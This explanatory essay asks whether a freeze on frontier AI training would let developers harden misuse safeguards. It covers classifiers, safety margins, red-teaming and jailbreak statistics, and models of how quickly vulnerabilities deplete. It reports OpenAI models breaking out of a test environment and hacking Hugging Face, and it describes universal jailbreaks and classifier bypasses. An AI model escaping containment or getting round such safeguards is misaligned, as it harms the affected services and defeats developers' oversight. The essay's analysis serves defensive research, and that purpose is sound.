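# Hardening misuse safeguards while frontier AI capability is frozen

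## What a pause in training would freeze, and why that might help defenders

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them on large computing clusters and sell access to them over the internet. A model that helps a programmer find a security flaw can also help a criminal exploit one, so the companies add safeguards, which are measures that stop or deter harmful use of a deployed model. They train the model to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts and ban some of them, and decide who gets access. People who want harmful help look for ways around these measures. The companies fix the gaps they learn of, but they have to redo some of this work when a stronger model arrives.

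A training pause would remove that last step. The term, like "frozen frontier," means a halt to training models more capable than today's best while existing models stay deployed. Customers would keep using the models, attackers would keep attacking them, and developers would keep building safeguards. The hope is that safeguard developers could catch up once model capabilities stop increasing.

### Where the line runs

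Some proposals to pause AI would not leave today's models in use. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the other developers pause too once they hear of it. The developer whose model failed then works out why and puts precautions in place, and work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold. The paper considers four ways to hold companies to this: public pressure alone, a contract among the developers, a single auditor who tests everybody's models, and a law. Alaga and Schuett found the auditor particularly promising and thought a legal requirement should eventually follow.

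The pause that Alaga and Schuett propose covers more than training. It also stops deployment of the failed model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already on the market, and holds back publication of related research. They think it would be inconsistent to make a developer stop developing a model but still let it deploy that model. This is a fair objection to freezing only capability if the danger lies in a model already on sale, but a much weaker one if the worry is about the next model. Today's models may then be tolerable to keep in use even though their safeguards could be better, and hardening those safeguards makes sense in that situation.

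It is also hard to decide which training a pause should cover. Teaching a model to refuse is itself a kind of training, so a ban on all training would freeze one of the safeguards along with the models. The pause Alaga and Schuett describe covers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), yet they also want developers to use fine-tuning during the pause to make the model safer. They concede that some safety techniques also improve capabilities, and suggest limiting the data and computing power for such work and capping the capability gains it may bring. A pause on *more capable* models could allow this kind of retraining, but someone would have to check that it made the model safer without also making it more capable.

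Hardening also does not help with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because its developer cannot patch or withdraw it. Alaga and Schuett therefore want developers who join their scheme not to release frontier models this way.

### The safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, reports that its members typically combine several layers of protection.

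Refusal training works on the model itself. After the main training run, the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests paired with proper refusals, or rewards it for answers that human raters or other AI systems prefer. According to the Forum, this changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capability, so the dangerous knowledge remains. The Forum also warns that too much of this training makes the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

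A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as harmful. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Others, called probes, are very simple detectors that pick up patterns in the main model's internal calculations while it produces an answer, so they run quickly and need little computing power. Any classifier will sometimes block a harmless request by mistake, which is called a false positive. Developers can also deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

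Monitoring and account enforcement work more slowly and over longer stretches of use. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, human reviewers look at some of the unclear cases, and the company can end a session, ban an account or, in severe cases, contact the police. The Forum considers people better than machines at judging ambiguous cases, at least for now, but human review is slow and reviewers are in short supply.

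Access rules determine who can use a model and with what restrictions. In know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a developer verifies a user's identity before granting access or loosening restrictions. A verified medical researcher, for example, might get a version of the model that discusses pathogens more freely. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a small, closely monitored group and later to the public.

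A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. One may work on a single question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it much more useful to anyone who needs help with a whole project. The harm a jailbreak causes depends on the capability gain, or uplift, which is what the jailbroken model gives attackers beyond the tools they already have. Developers use red-teaming to find jailbreaks before hostile users do. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses.

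### The argument for hardening

The case that a pause would help the defenders goes roughly as follows.

1. Each new model brings new capabilities to guard and a partly new attack surface, that is, openings that earlier testing did not cover.
2. Safeguard teams work against launch dates, so they ship protections with less testing than they would like.
3. A training pause removes both pressures.
4. So, during a pause, safeguards improve relative to attackers.

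This argument is reconstructed from partial statements. Alaga and Schuett count extra time for safety research among the main benefits of a pause, particularly because researchers could spend it on real models that pose real dangers, whereas much earlier safety work was theoretical or used toy systems. They also expect that developers who had neglected safety would be "able to catch up", by which they mean catch up with more careful companies. They acknowledge that their list of benefits rests on plausibility, since nobody had yet tried the scheme.

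A more recent version comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower capability gains "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In 2023 he had thought little of the idea. He believed nobody could say what they would do with the extra time, because that year's models were too weak for people to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks people can learn a great deal from the 2026 models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar reason for his own company's slowdown in August, saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (AFP, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, 2026).

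Neither man made the full argument above. Amodei is mostly concerned with alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his intended uses of the time as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more testing and evaluation. Only the last bears directly on jailbreaks. He uses "pacing" to mean slowing training rather than halting it. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was describing a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. The same essay attributes the risk of misuse to the safeguards developers build and how they test them, which is a reason to improve safeguards but does not establish that a pause is the way to do it.

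**The first premise** is the best supported of the four, and OpenAI's handling of its model Astra illustrates it well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's judgement that Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company decided that it needed stronger protection than its predecessors. OpenAI also had to redo some of its testing. It reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure Astra's defences still covered them, and began a new wave of red-teaming. The carry-over, which is the share of past safeguard testing that still counts when a new model replaces the old one, was evidently partial in Astra's case. Probes also generally need retraining for each new model version, though this is often quick, according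 to the Frontier Model Forum.

The Astra figures also complicate the argument. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. These results predict little about jailbreaks that attackers have yet to invent. Still, the improvement arrived with a new model. OpenAI credits new training techniques, and it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026. If those techniques would work equally well on an old model, a pause would not hold defenders back here. If they depend on a fresh training run or on the new model's greater ability, a pause would close off one of the main ways safeguards have been improving. The comparison can't show which is true, because the model and the training method changed together.

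The evidence on launch dates is thinner. Alaga and Schuett observe that developers have an incentive to deploy quickly while evaluations take time, and note that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google said it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take. This establishes a motive, but it doesn't measure how many weeks of testing developers give up to meet a launch date, or how many jailbreaks that testing would have caught. OpenAI's forecast for Astra is a little more concrete. The company expected the safeguards at launch to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately intended, and planned to keep adjusting them afterwards. OpenAI seems to have used a wide safety margin in place of tuning it had not yet done, although a cautious company with plenty of time might have chosen the same.

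A pause would remove the first pressure by stopping the arrival of stronger models, but it would only weaken the second. Companies would still compete for customers with the models they have, and customers who keep running into false positives complain or leave. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers may keep improving their algorithms while large training runs are off limits, so that capabilities jump when the pause ends. Safeguards that a team had spent a year fitting to one model might then transfer poorly to a much more capable successor.

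The step to the conclusion is weaker than the premises. The first three premises concern only defenders, but the conclusion compares them with attackers, who would also keep learning about the unchanging model. The argument works only if an extra month helps the people fixing weaknesses more than the people looking for them. Neither Alaga and Schuett nor Amodei argue for that, and they didn't need to, because they were concerned with whether developers understand their own models well enough to continue.

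### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI has already paused training for two weeks to do hardening work. In July 2026, its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, along with four services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development.

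OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the pause. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let the work restart case by case. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead.

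OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems. It strengthened the isolation around programs that run model-written code, and arranged its network controls so that one compromised program would not by itself open a way to the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are supposed to pause the run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

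All of this hardened research systems against the models' own actions, not deployed models against people trying to misuse them. In its September account of Astra, OpenAI also treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm, and it places the two-week pause under the second. The episode is therefore some evidence that a halt lets a company do security work it had not managed at full speed, but it gives no information about jailbreaks.

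Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its launch while it strengthened and tested protections against cyber misuse. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if capabilities outran its ability to control them, but withdrew the promise in February 2026. The Astra delay gave OpenAI time to work on misuse safeguards, and it believed the results were good enough for release. But that work took place before launch, when only OpenAI's own testers and others it had invited were attacking the model. If frontier capability were frozen, the models already released would stay in public use throughout. The closest precedent for hardening such a model is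 Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, after which the same model returned with new safeguards.

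## The arithmetic of finding and fixing weaknesses

Freezing a model's capability helps defenders only if their fixes add up faster than attackers can exploit the weaknesses that remain. Software engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1980s because they need to know how long to test a program before they can trust it. Their main result is a short formula that shows what a training pause would have to change to help, though it can't measure how safe a real AI model is.

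### Why the failure rate falls slowly

Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. He started from a result about software reliability. If testers run a large program and remove the bug behind each failure, then after T hours the program fails at a rate of about K/T per hour, where K is a constant that depends on the code's initial quality. With K around 1, a program needs about 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Anderson argues that the formula also holds for any one kind of bug, including security holes, as long as there are enough of them for averages to be meaningful.

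Testers find the easy bugs first. They will find a bug that turns up every ten minutes within an afternoon, but they will probably never find one that turns up every ten years. After T hours of testing, most of the bugs that take much less than T hours to find are gone, and those that take much longer rarely appear. Most of the remaining failures therefore come from bugs that take roughly T hours to find.

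The K/T pattern appears when bugs are spread evenly across levels of difficulty, with as many taking 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as taking 10,000 to 100,000. If K is 1, each of these tenfold bands holds about 2.3 bugs. Clearing the next band takes ten times as much work as all the testing so far and cuts the failure rate to a tenth. Another band then remains, so the rate never reaches zero unless the testers try every possible input.

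Anderson gives a short proof, from earlier work with Brady and Ball, that a program that starts with N₀ bugs can be expected to fail at most N₀/t times in the next test after t tests. Let N be the number of bugs left after t tests and E the expected number of failures in the next test. Each failure removes one bug, so N falls at the rate E. The sum N + Et therefore changes at the rate −E + E + t(dE/dt) = t(dE/dt), which can't be positive because removing bugs never raises the failure rate. So N + Et never exceeds its starting value, N₀, and since N can't be negative, E is at most N₀/t.

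This gives only an upper bound on E. The claim that E stays close to K/t needs a looser argument, which holds only when the number of tests is far larger than the number of bugs and far smaller than the number of possible inputs.

Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, so one turns up roughly every 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will remove about a thousand bugs, which is 0.1% of the total, and the failure rate will barely fall. An attacker needs only one of the remaining 999,000. If an AI model's weaknesses are like this, a year of testing during a freeze would achieve very little.

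Anderson's answer to his original question was that, in the ideal case, publishing the code helps neither side. If hiding the code makes bugs seven times harder to find, it slows attackers sevenfold, but it also slows outside testers, who leave more bugs behind, and the two effects cancel. Defenders gain only if they can search more easily than attackers can. AI developers have some of this advantage because they can inspect their classifiers' scores and the model's internal calculations, while an attacker sees only which requests get through.

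### A worked example

Suppose K is 1. Defenders and attackers each put in 1,000 hours a week. Defenders fix the weaknesses they find, and attackers keep theirs secret. The developer releases a new model every 8 weeks with a carry-over of 0.5, so half of the earlier testing still counts for the new model. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The testing total T then settles into a cycle. It is 8,000 hours when a model comes out, climbs to 16,000 over the next 8 weeks, and halves at the next release. A break occurs when attackers find a weakness that nobody has fixed. The expected number of breaks per week is 1,000 × K/T, which falls as T grows. Over a whole cycle, the expected number is ln(16,000/8,000) = ln 2 = 0.69. A year has 6.5 cycles, so attackers can expect about 4.5 breaks a year.

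If the model is frozen at the end of a cycle, when T is 16,000, and defenders keep adding 1,000 hours a week, T reaches 68,000 after 52 weeks. Attackers can expect ln(68/16) ≈ 1.4 breaks in that year, less than a third as many as without the freeze. They find about one every 16 weeks at the start of the year and about one every 68 weeks at the end. In a second frozen year, they can expect another 0.57 breaks.

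Without the freeze, a new release would make half of the testing obsolete. The freeze prevents that loss, so it helps less when a release would have made less of the testing obsolete.

| Carry-over | Testing hours over a cycle | Breaks a year, new model every 8 weeks | Breaks in a frozen year | Breaks in a frozen year, attackers' hours doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,667 to 10,667 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
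| 0.5 | 8,000 to 16,000 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 24,000 to 32,000 | 1.9 | 0.97 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 72,000 to 80,000 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

With full carry-over the freeze gains nothing. T grows by 52,000 hours a year whether or not new models arrive.

The case for a pause as a way to harden safeguards therefore depends heavily on carry-over, which developers could also try to raise directly. If the developer in the example kept releasing models but raised carry-over from 0.5 to 0.9, attackers could expect about 1.8 breaks in the first year, slightly more than the 1.4 under a freeze. The yearly figure would then keep falling toward 0.68 without any halt in training. It is unclear whether anyone knows how to raise carry-over that far.

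Breaks rise in proportion to attackers' hours. If those hours double to 2,000 a week, breaks go from 4.5 to 9.0 in an ordinary year and from 1.4 to 2.9 in a frozen one. The freeze still cuts breaks by the same proportion, but a frozen year with doubled attacker hours can be worse than an ordinary year with the original hours. To cancel the freeze's gain, attackers would need about 3.1 times as many hours at a carry-over of 0.5, about twice as many at 0.75, and less than 1.4 times as many at 0.9. Better tools could have the same effect without more attackers by making each hour more productive. If defenders also doubled their hours, breaks would return to the original figures, because only the ratio between the two sides matters.

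The example is pessimistic for defenders because it assumes that attackers' finds stay secret. If the developer noticed and fixed every break, attackers' hours would count as testing too, and the 4.5 and the 1.4 in the original example would both fall by half. Doubling the attackers' hours would then raise the number of breaks by a third instead of doubling it. Defenders learn only from the breaks they notice, which is one reason to invest in monitoring during a pause.

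Some of the benefit would outlast the pause. With a carry-over of 0.5, the first release after a frozen year would cut T from 68,000 hours to 34,000, and attackers could expect 0.21 breaks in the following 8 weeks instead of 0.69. By the fourth release, the expected number of breaks would be above 0.5 again.

### Does frozen software run out of holes?

A released version of an operating system is close to a frozen target for researchers. Its code changes little apart from fixes, and people go on reporting vulnerabilities in it for years. If testing uses up the supply of vulnerabilities, the reports should become less frequent.

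Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), found little sign that finding and fixing vulnerabilities reduces the rate at which new ones are reported. He used a public database run by the American standards agency NIST to count the vulnerabilities reported in each quarter after the release of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), FreeBSD 4.0 (39) and RedHat Linux 7.0 (51). He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the counts, and neither showed a statistically significant decline for any of the four. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall.

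Rescorla then pooled all the data, knowing this would exaggerate any decline because newer programs had not existed long enough to have old vulnerabilities. Even so, his best case was that half the vulnerabilities would still be undiscovered after about two and a half years (elsewhere in the paper he gives three and a half). He could not rule out that there was no decline in the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities.

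He admits that the data were poor. The database often listed only recent versions as affected, which made old holes look recent. A more basic problem is that nobody had recorded how many people were searching. A steady flow of reports could come from an endless supply of holes, or from a shrinking supply that more and more people are searching. Under the K/T formula, if the failure rate halved while people doubled their weekly search hours, the number of reports per week would stay the same.

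In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter returned to the question with better dates for when each vulnerability first appeared, which they found by searching OpenBSD's record of code changes. They chose this operating system because its developers had long put security first, so if it showed no improvement, ordinary software probably wouldn't either. They followed it through fifteen versions, from May 1998 to November 2005. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of those 87 fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the uncertainty ranges for the two figures did not overlap.

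The decline was slow, though. Half of the old vulnerabilities that people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven standard reliability curves to the data, and only one passed their tests. On that curve, the expected number of reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024 a day over seven and a half years. The curve has the same shape as K/T with a head start, as if people had already been testing the code at the same pace for six to seven years before the study began. Ozment and Schechter estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities by the end, but that figure is hard to interpret because this kind of curve has no upper limit on the total.

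Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) had reached a more hopeful estimate from a smaller set of OpenBSD data. He later added a note warning that the decline starts later and is slower than he had first thought. Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox data, and found that both become less vulnerable with age.

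On balance, the evidence favours slow depletion of vulnerabilities, at least in software that somebody works hard to secure. Rescorla's finding of a flat trend relies on less accurate dating of vulnerabilities, though neither study could measure the effort spent looking for them. Even in OpenBSD, the rate of reports took about seven and a half years to halve, which is slow enough to worry anyone planning a pause of a year or two. The failure rate in the worked example falls to less than a quarter in one year, largely because the assumed testing total starts so low that a year of work more than quadruples it. OpenBSD's developers had already audited the code heavily before the study began, so a year of further work added proportionally less.

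Depletion also depends on who is looking, because a new kind of searcher can find bugs in old code that previous searchers had effectively stopped finding. According to the security vendor Arms Cyber, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD in 2026. The bug had been in the code through most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades afterwards.

Other evidence suggests that leaving a target unchanged can help attackers. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied 700 releases of 38 widely used software packages, including operating systems, browsers and servers. In 431 releases (62%), the wait from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the wait from the first to the second, the opposite of what we would expect if the easiest vulnerabilities were found first. They call this initial quiet period the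 honeymoon. It lasted 110 days in the median release, and the first wait was typically 1.54 times as long as the second.

Clark and colleagues' explanation is that attackers need time to learn a system. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected earlier versions, so it was an old hole that nobody had noticed. The honeymoon before that first discovery was also shorter when the hole was in old code. They conclude that reusing code helps attackers, who have already studied it.

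A frozen model would give attackers the same advantage for as long as the freeze lasted, and new releases would no longer interrupt their learning. The effect is moderate, however. If holes turned up at random at a constant rate, the first wait would be the longer one in half of all releases, compared with the observed 62%. Some of the quiet may also come from slow adoption, since few attackers bother with software that hardly anyone has installed. A popular AI model gets millions of users quickly, and its honeymoon may be short for that reason alone.

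### Where AI models differ from software

The formula assumes that a fix removes one weakness and adds none. This is sometimes false for software patches, and there is reason to expect it to be false more often for AI safeguards. A programmer can change one line of code and leave the rest alone, but retraining a classifier, or the model itself, changes how it responds to many kinds of inputs, including ones the developer has already tested. Each update then works like a small model release, with a carry-over below 1. If the developer in the worked example updated the safeguards every 8 weeks during the freeze, and each update invalidated 10% of the earlier testing, the frozen year would bring about 1.7 breaks instead of 1.4, which is still far fewer than 4.5. If each update invalidated half of the earlier testing, the total would soon return to 4.5 a year, and the freeze would have no benefit.

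It also assumes that weaknesses are separate items which testers can count and cross off. This is awkward even for software, where Ozment and Schechter had to decide when several related reports were really one vulnerability, and grouped those found within a few days of each other. It is harder with jailbreaks. One of the four scores in Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks measures breadth, the number of targets, tasks or types of attack on which a single technique works. The scale also lets staff raise a rating when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Such a weakness stays open however much testing is done. Shared causes can also help defenders, since one fix may close many holes.

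The formula counts all breaks equally, but they differ in severity. Anthropic's severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and the company intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. A year of frozen capability with 1.4 expected breaks could be fine if they were all narrow, but a single universal jailbreak for a dangerous capability could undo the whole benefit.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says in a footnote that software vulnerabilities are "more straightforwardly discovered and patched" than jailbreaks, and the company considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Anthropic gives no figures for the comparison, which it made while explaining why researchers had got past its own model's safeguards. If jailbreaks are harder to discover, that slows attackers and testers alike, and by Anderson's argument the effects roughly cancel,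 but if they are harder to patch, only defenders are worse off.

Patching speed matters because the formula assumes that testers fix a bug as soon as they find it. Anderson mentions a study in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. With 1.4 breaks a year, attackers have about three days of access a year if the developer notices and fixes each break within two days, and nearly three months if it takes two months.

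AI developers that run a model on their own servers have the advantage of being able to change its safeguards for everyone at once. Rescorla's case against publishing vulnerabilities relied partly on users being slow to install patches, which left many machines exposed months after a fix came out. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

Testers may also run out of ideas while the model still has weaknesses. The formula treats testing as random, but people look for the kinds of weaknesses they know how to find. Anderson notes that one person can test a program until it seems very reliable, and then a second tester quickly finds several bugs. An hour from an experienced team that has attacked the same model for a year is probably worth less than an hour from a newcomer, so a developer that just adds up hours will overestimate T.

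Nobody seems to have measured carry-over for AI safeguards directly. The closest evidence is a count from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers to report weaknesses in these safeguards. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 previously known jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model three days after its release, which cut testing short.

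Carry-over depends on how many old holes were closed and how many new ones came with Fable 5. These figures measure only the first, so they don't establish that carry-over is high, even though most of the old jailbreaks failed on the newest model. The drop from 91 to 11 also came with much stronger safeguards around the model, so a good part of it may have nothing to do with the model being new. A developer could have put stronger classifiers around Opus 4.8 without training a more capable model.

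## Classifiers: what can be improved without changing the model

Most classifiers are separate programs that sit in front of a model, so a developer can replace one without changing the model. This makes them the obvious thing to work on during a training pause, though developers can also work on them while training continues.

### How a developer builds a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method Anthropic uses. The developer first writes a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and what it should allow. In the paper's example, on chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading suppliers' checks. The much longer permitted list includes cooking, cleaning products and school chemistry. It even includes other kinds of harmful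 requests, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

Language models then write the training examples. Sharma and colleagues use a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer everything, to produce questions and answers in each category. A second step removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating the remaining ones, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer also adds ordinary harmless conversations so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag everything.

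The classifier usually starts as an existing language model that is smaller than the one it guards. Sharma and colleagues fine-tune two such models, one to check the user's input and one to check the guarded model's output. The output classifier gives a new score after every token (a word or part of a word). It learns to estimate p(y = 1 | first t tokens), the probability that the full answer will be harmful given the t tokens written so far.

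The developer next chooses a threshold, the score above which the system steps in. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. These limits included at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from a public collection of real chats, and at most 5 points on a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

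When a score crosses the threshold, the system blocks the request or cuts the answer off partway, but the cutoff can come too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases (1.17%) the user would already have seen something harmful.

The system can also hand the request to a weaker model. With Claude Fable 5, a flagged biology question goes to Opus 5, which gives less help to someone building a weapon, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The user still gets an answer, so false positives do less damage and the developer can tolerate more of them.

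To retrain a classifier, the developer edits the constitution, generates new examples, trains a new version and tests it. Editing a list is quick, but the rest is slower. Anthropic spent several weeks on one rewrite of Fable 5's biology constitution, and outside experts commented on the changes. Fixes can also make things worse for users at first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats.

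### The safety margin

A classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap, so lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

Because harmful requests are rare, a stricter classifier threshold can block many harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 requests. At a stricter threshold, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 1%, or about 10,000. The stricter threshold stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 2,250 for each additional harmful request stopped.

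Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a harmful request does H units of harm and blocking a harmless one does C, the developer should block any request whose probability of being harmful is above C/(C + H). If H is 999 times C, the threshold is 0.1%. The safety margin then consists of requests like those right at the threshold, of which 999 in 1,000 are harmless.

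Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests for Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as developing exploits, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and benign work such as debugging. The company aims to block the first two. To leave a safety margin, its classifiers also block some other requests. Most of these are low-risk work, much of which the company would rather allow, and some are benign.

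The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless requests in the margin, which the developer had no strong reason to block. Anthropic put the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 in this category. That is the company's assessment of attacks on its own product, but the idea is sound, since a wide margin means attackers must get further past the classifier to reach harmful requests.

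The formula also explains why a more capable model tends to launch with a wider margin. H grows with how much a jailbreak would increase an attacker's capability, so the same uncertain request becomes worth blocking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests indicated that the model could substantially help a malicious user. A pause would at least stop H from rising for this reason, and the developer could spend its time making the classifier more accurate.

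### The first system, January 2025

Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, and an estimated 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Over two months, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

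They sent in 113 reports, and none answered all ten questions. One seemed to, but this was because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues also think the best attempts did well partly by exploiting the grading, so their answers were less useful than the scores suggest.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any commercial product. A system that strict should be hard to break, so the result is weak evidence about the robustness of a system that customers would tolerate.

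A later version was much closer to being deployable. Sharma and colleagues wrote a fuller list of permitted topics, used more training data, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. On the prototype's subject matter, this reduced refusals to about 1.74% of traffic. Fewer of the red-teamers' earlier attacks succeeded, though those attacks weren't designed for the new version. Sharma and colleagues also built a version covering only chemical weapons, which stopped over 95% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, too little to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

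Chemists would have noticed the classifiers' false positives more than other users did. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions in a standard chemistry test and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level set. They blocked 3.4% of real users' chemistry conversations, in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a model guarded by classifiers and get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline. An automatic grader gave participants immediate feedback, which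 a real attacker would lack. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally have patched them.

Sharma and colleagues argue that imperfect protection can still greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success, because making a weapon takes many steps. In their simple model, an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best red-teamer got, on a generous reading, detailed answers for 60% of steps and partial ones for the rest, which gives a success rate of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77 per step. Over 50 steps, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 2 in a million, with a guarded one. This is a reduction by a factor of roughly 36,000 (the paper gives a median of about 100,000).

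The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker gets one try at each step. An attacker who notices that a step has failed can ask again or look elsewhere, which quickly shrinks the gap. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and call the calculation illustrative. It is useful mainly as an argument that universal jailbreaks matter more than narrow ones, rather than as an estimate.

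### The second system, January 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, began *Constitutional Classifiers++* by attacking the earlier design more intensively. Paid red-teamers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the red-teamers who found them estimated that each took 27 hours on average.

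The main flaw was that separate classifiers checked the question and the answer, so neither had both. The new design uses a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This was more robust in testing but raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%. To run the exchange classifier less often, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier first, which checked all traffic and passed on only about 10%.

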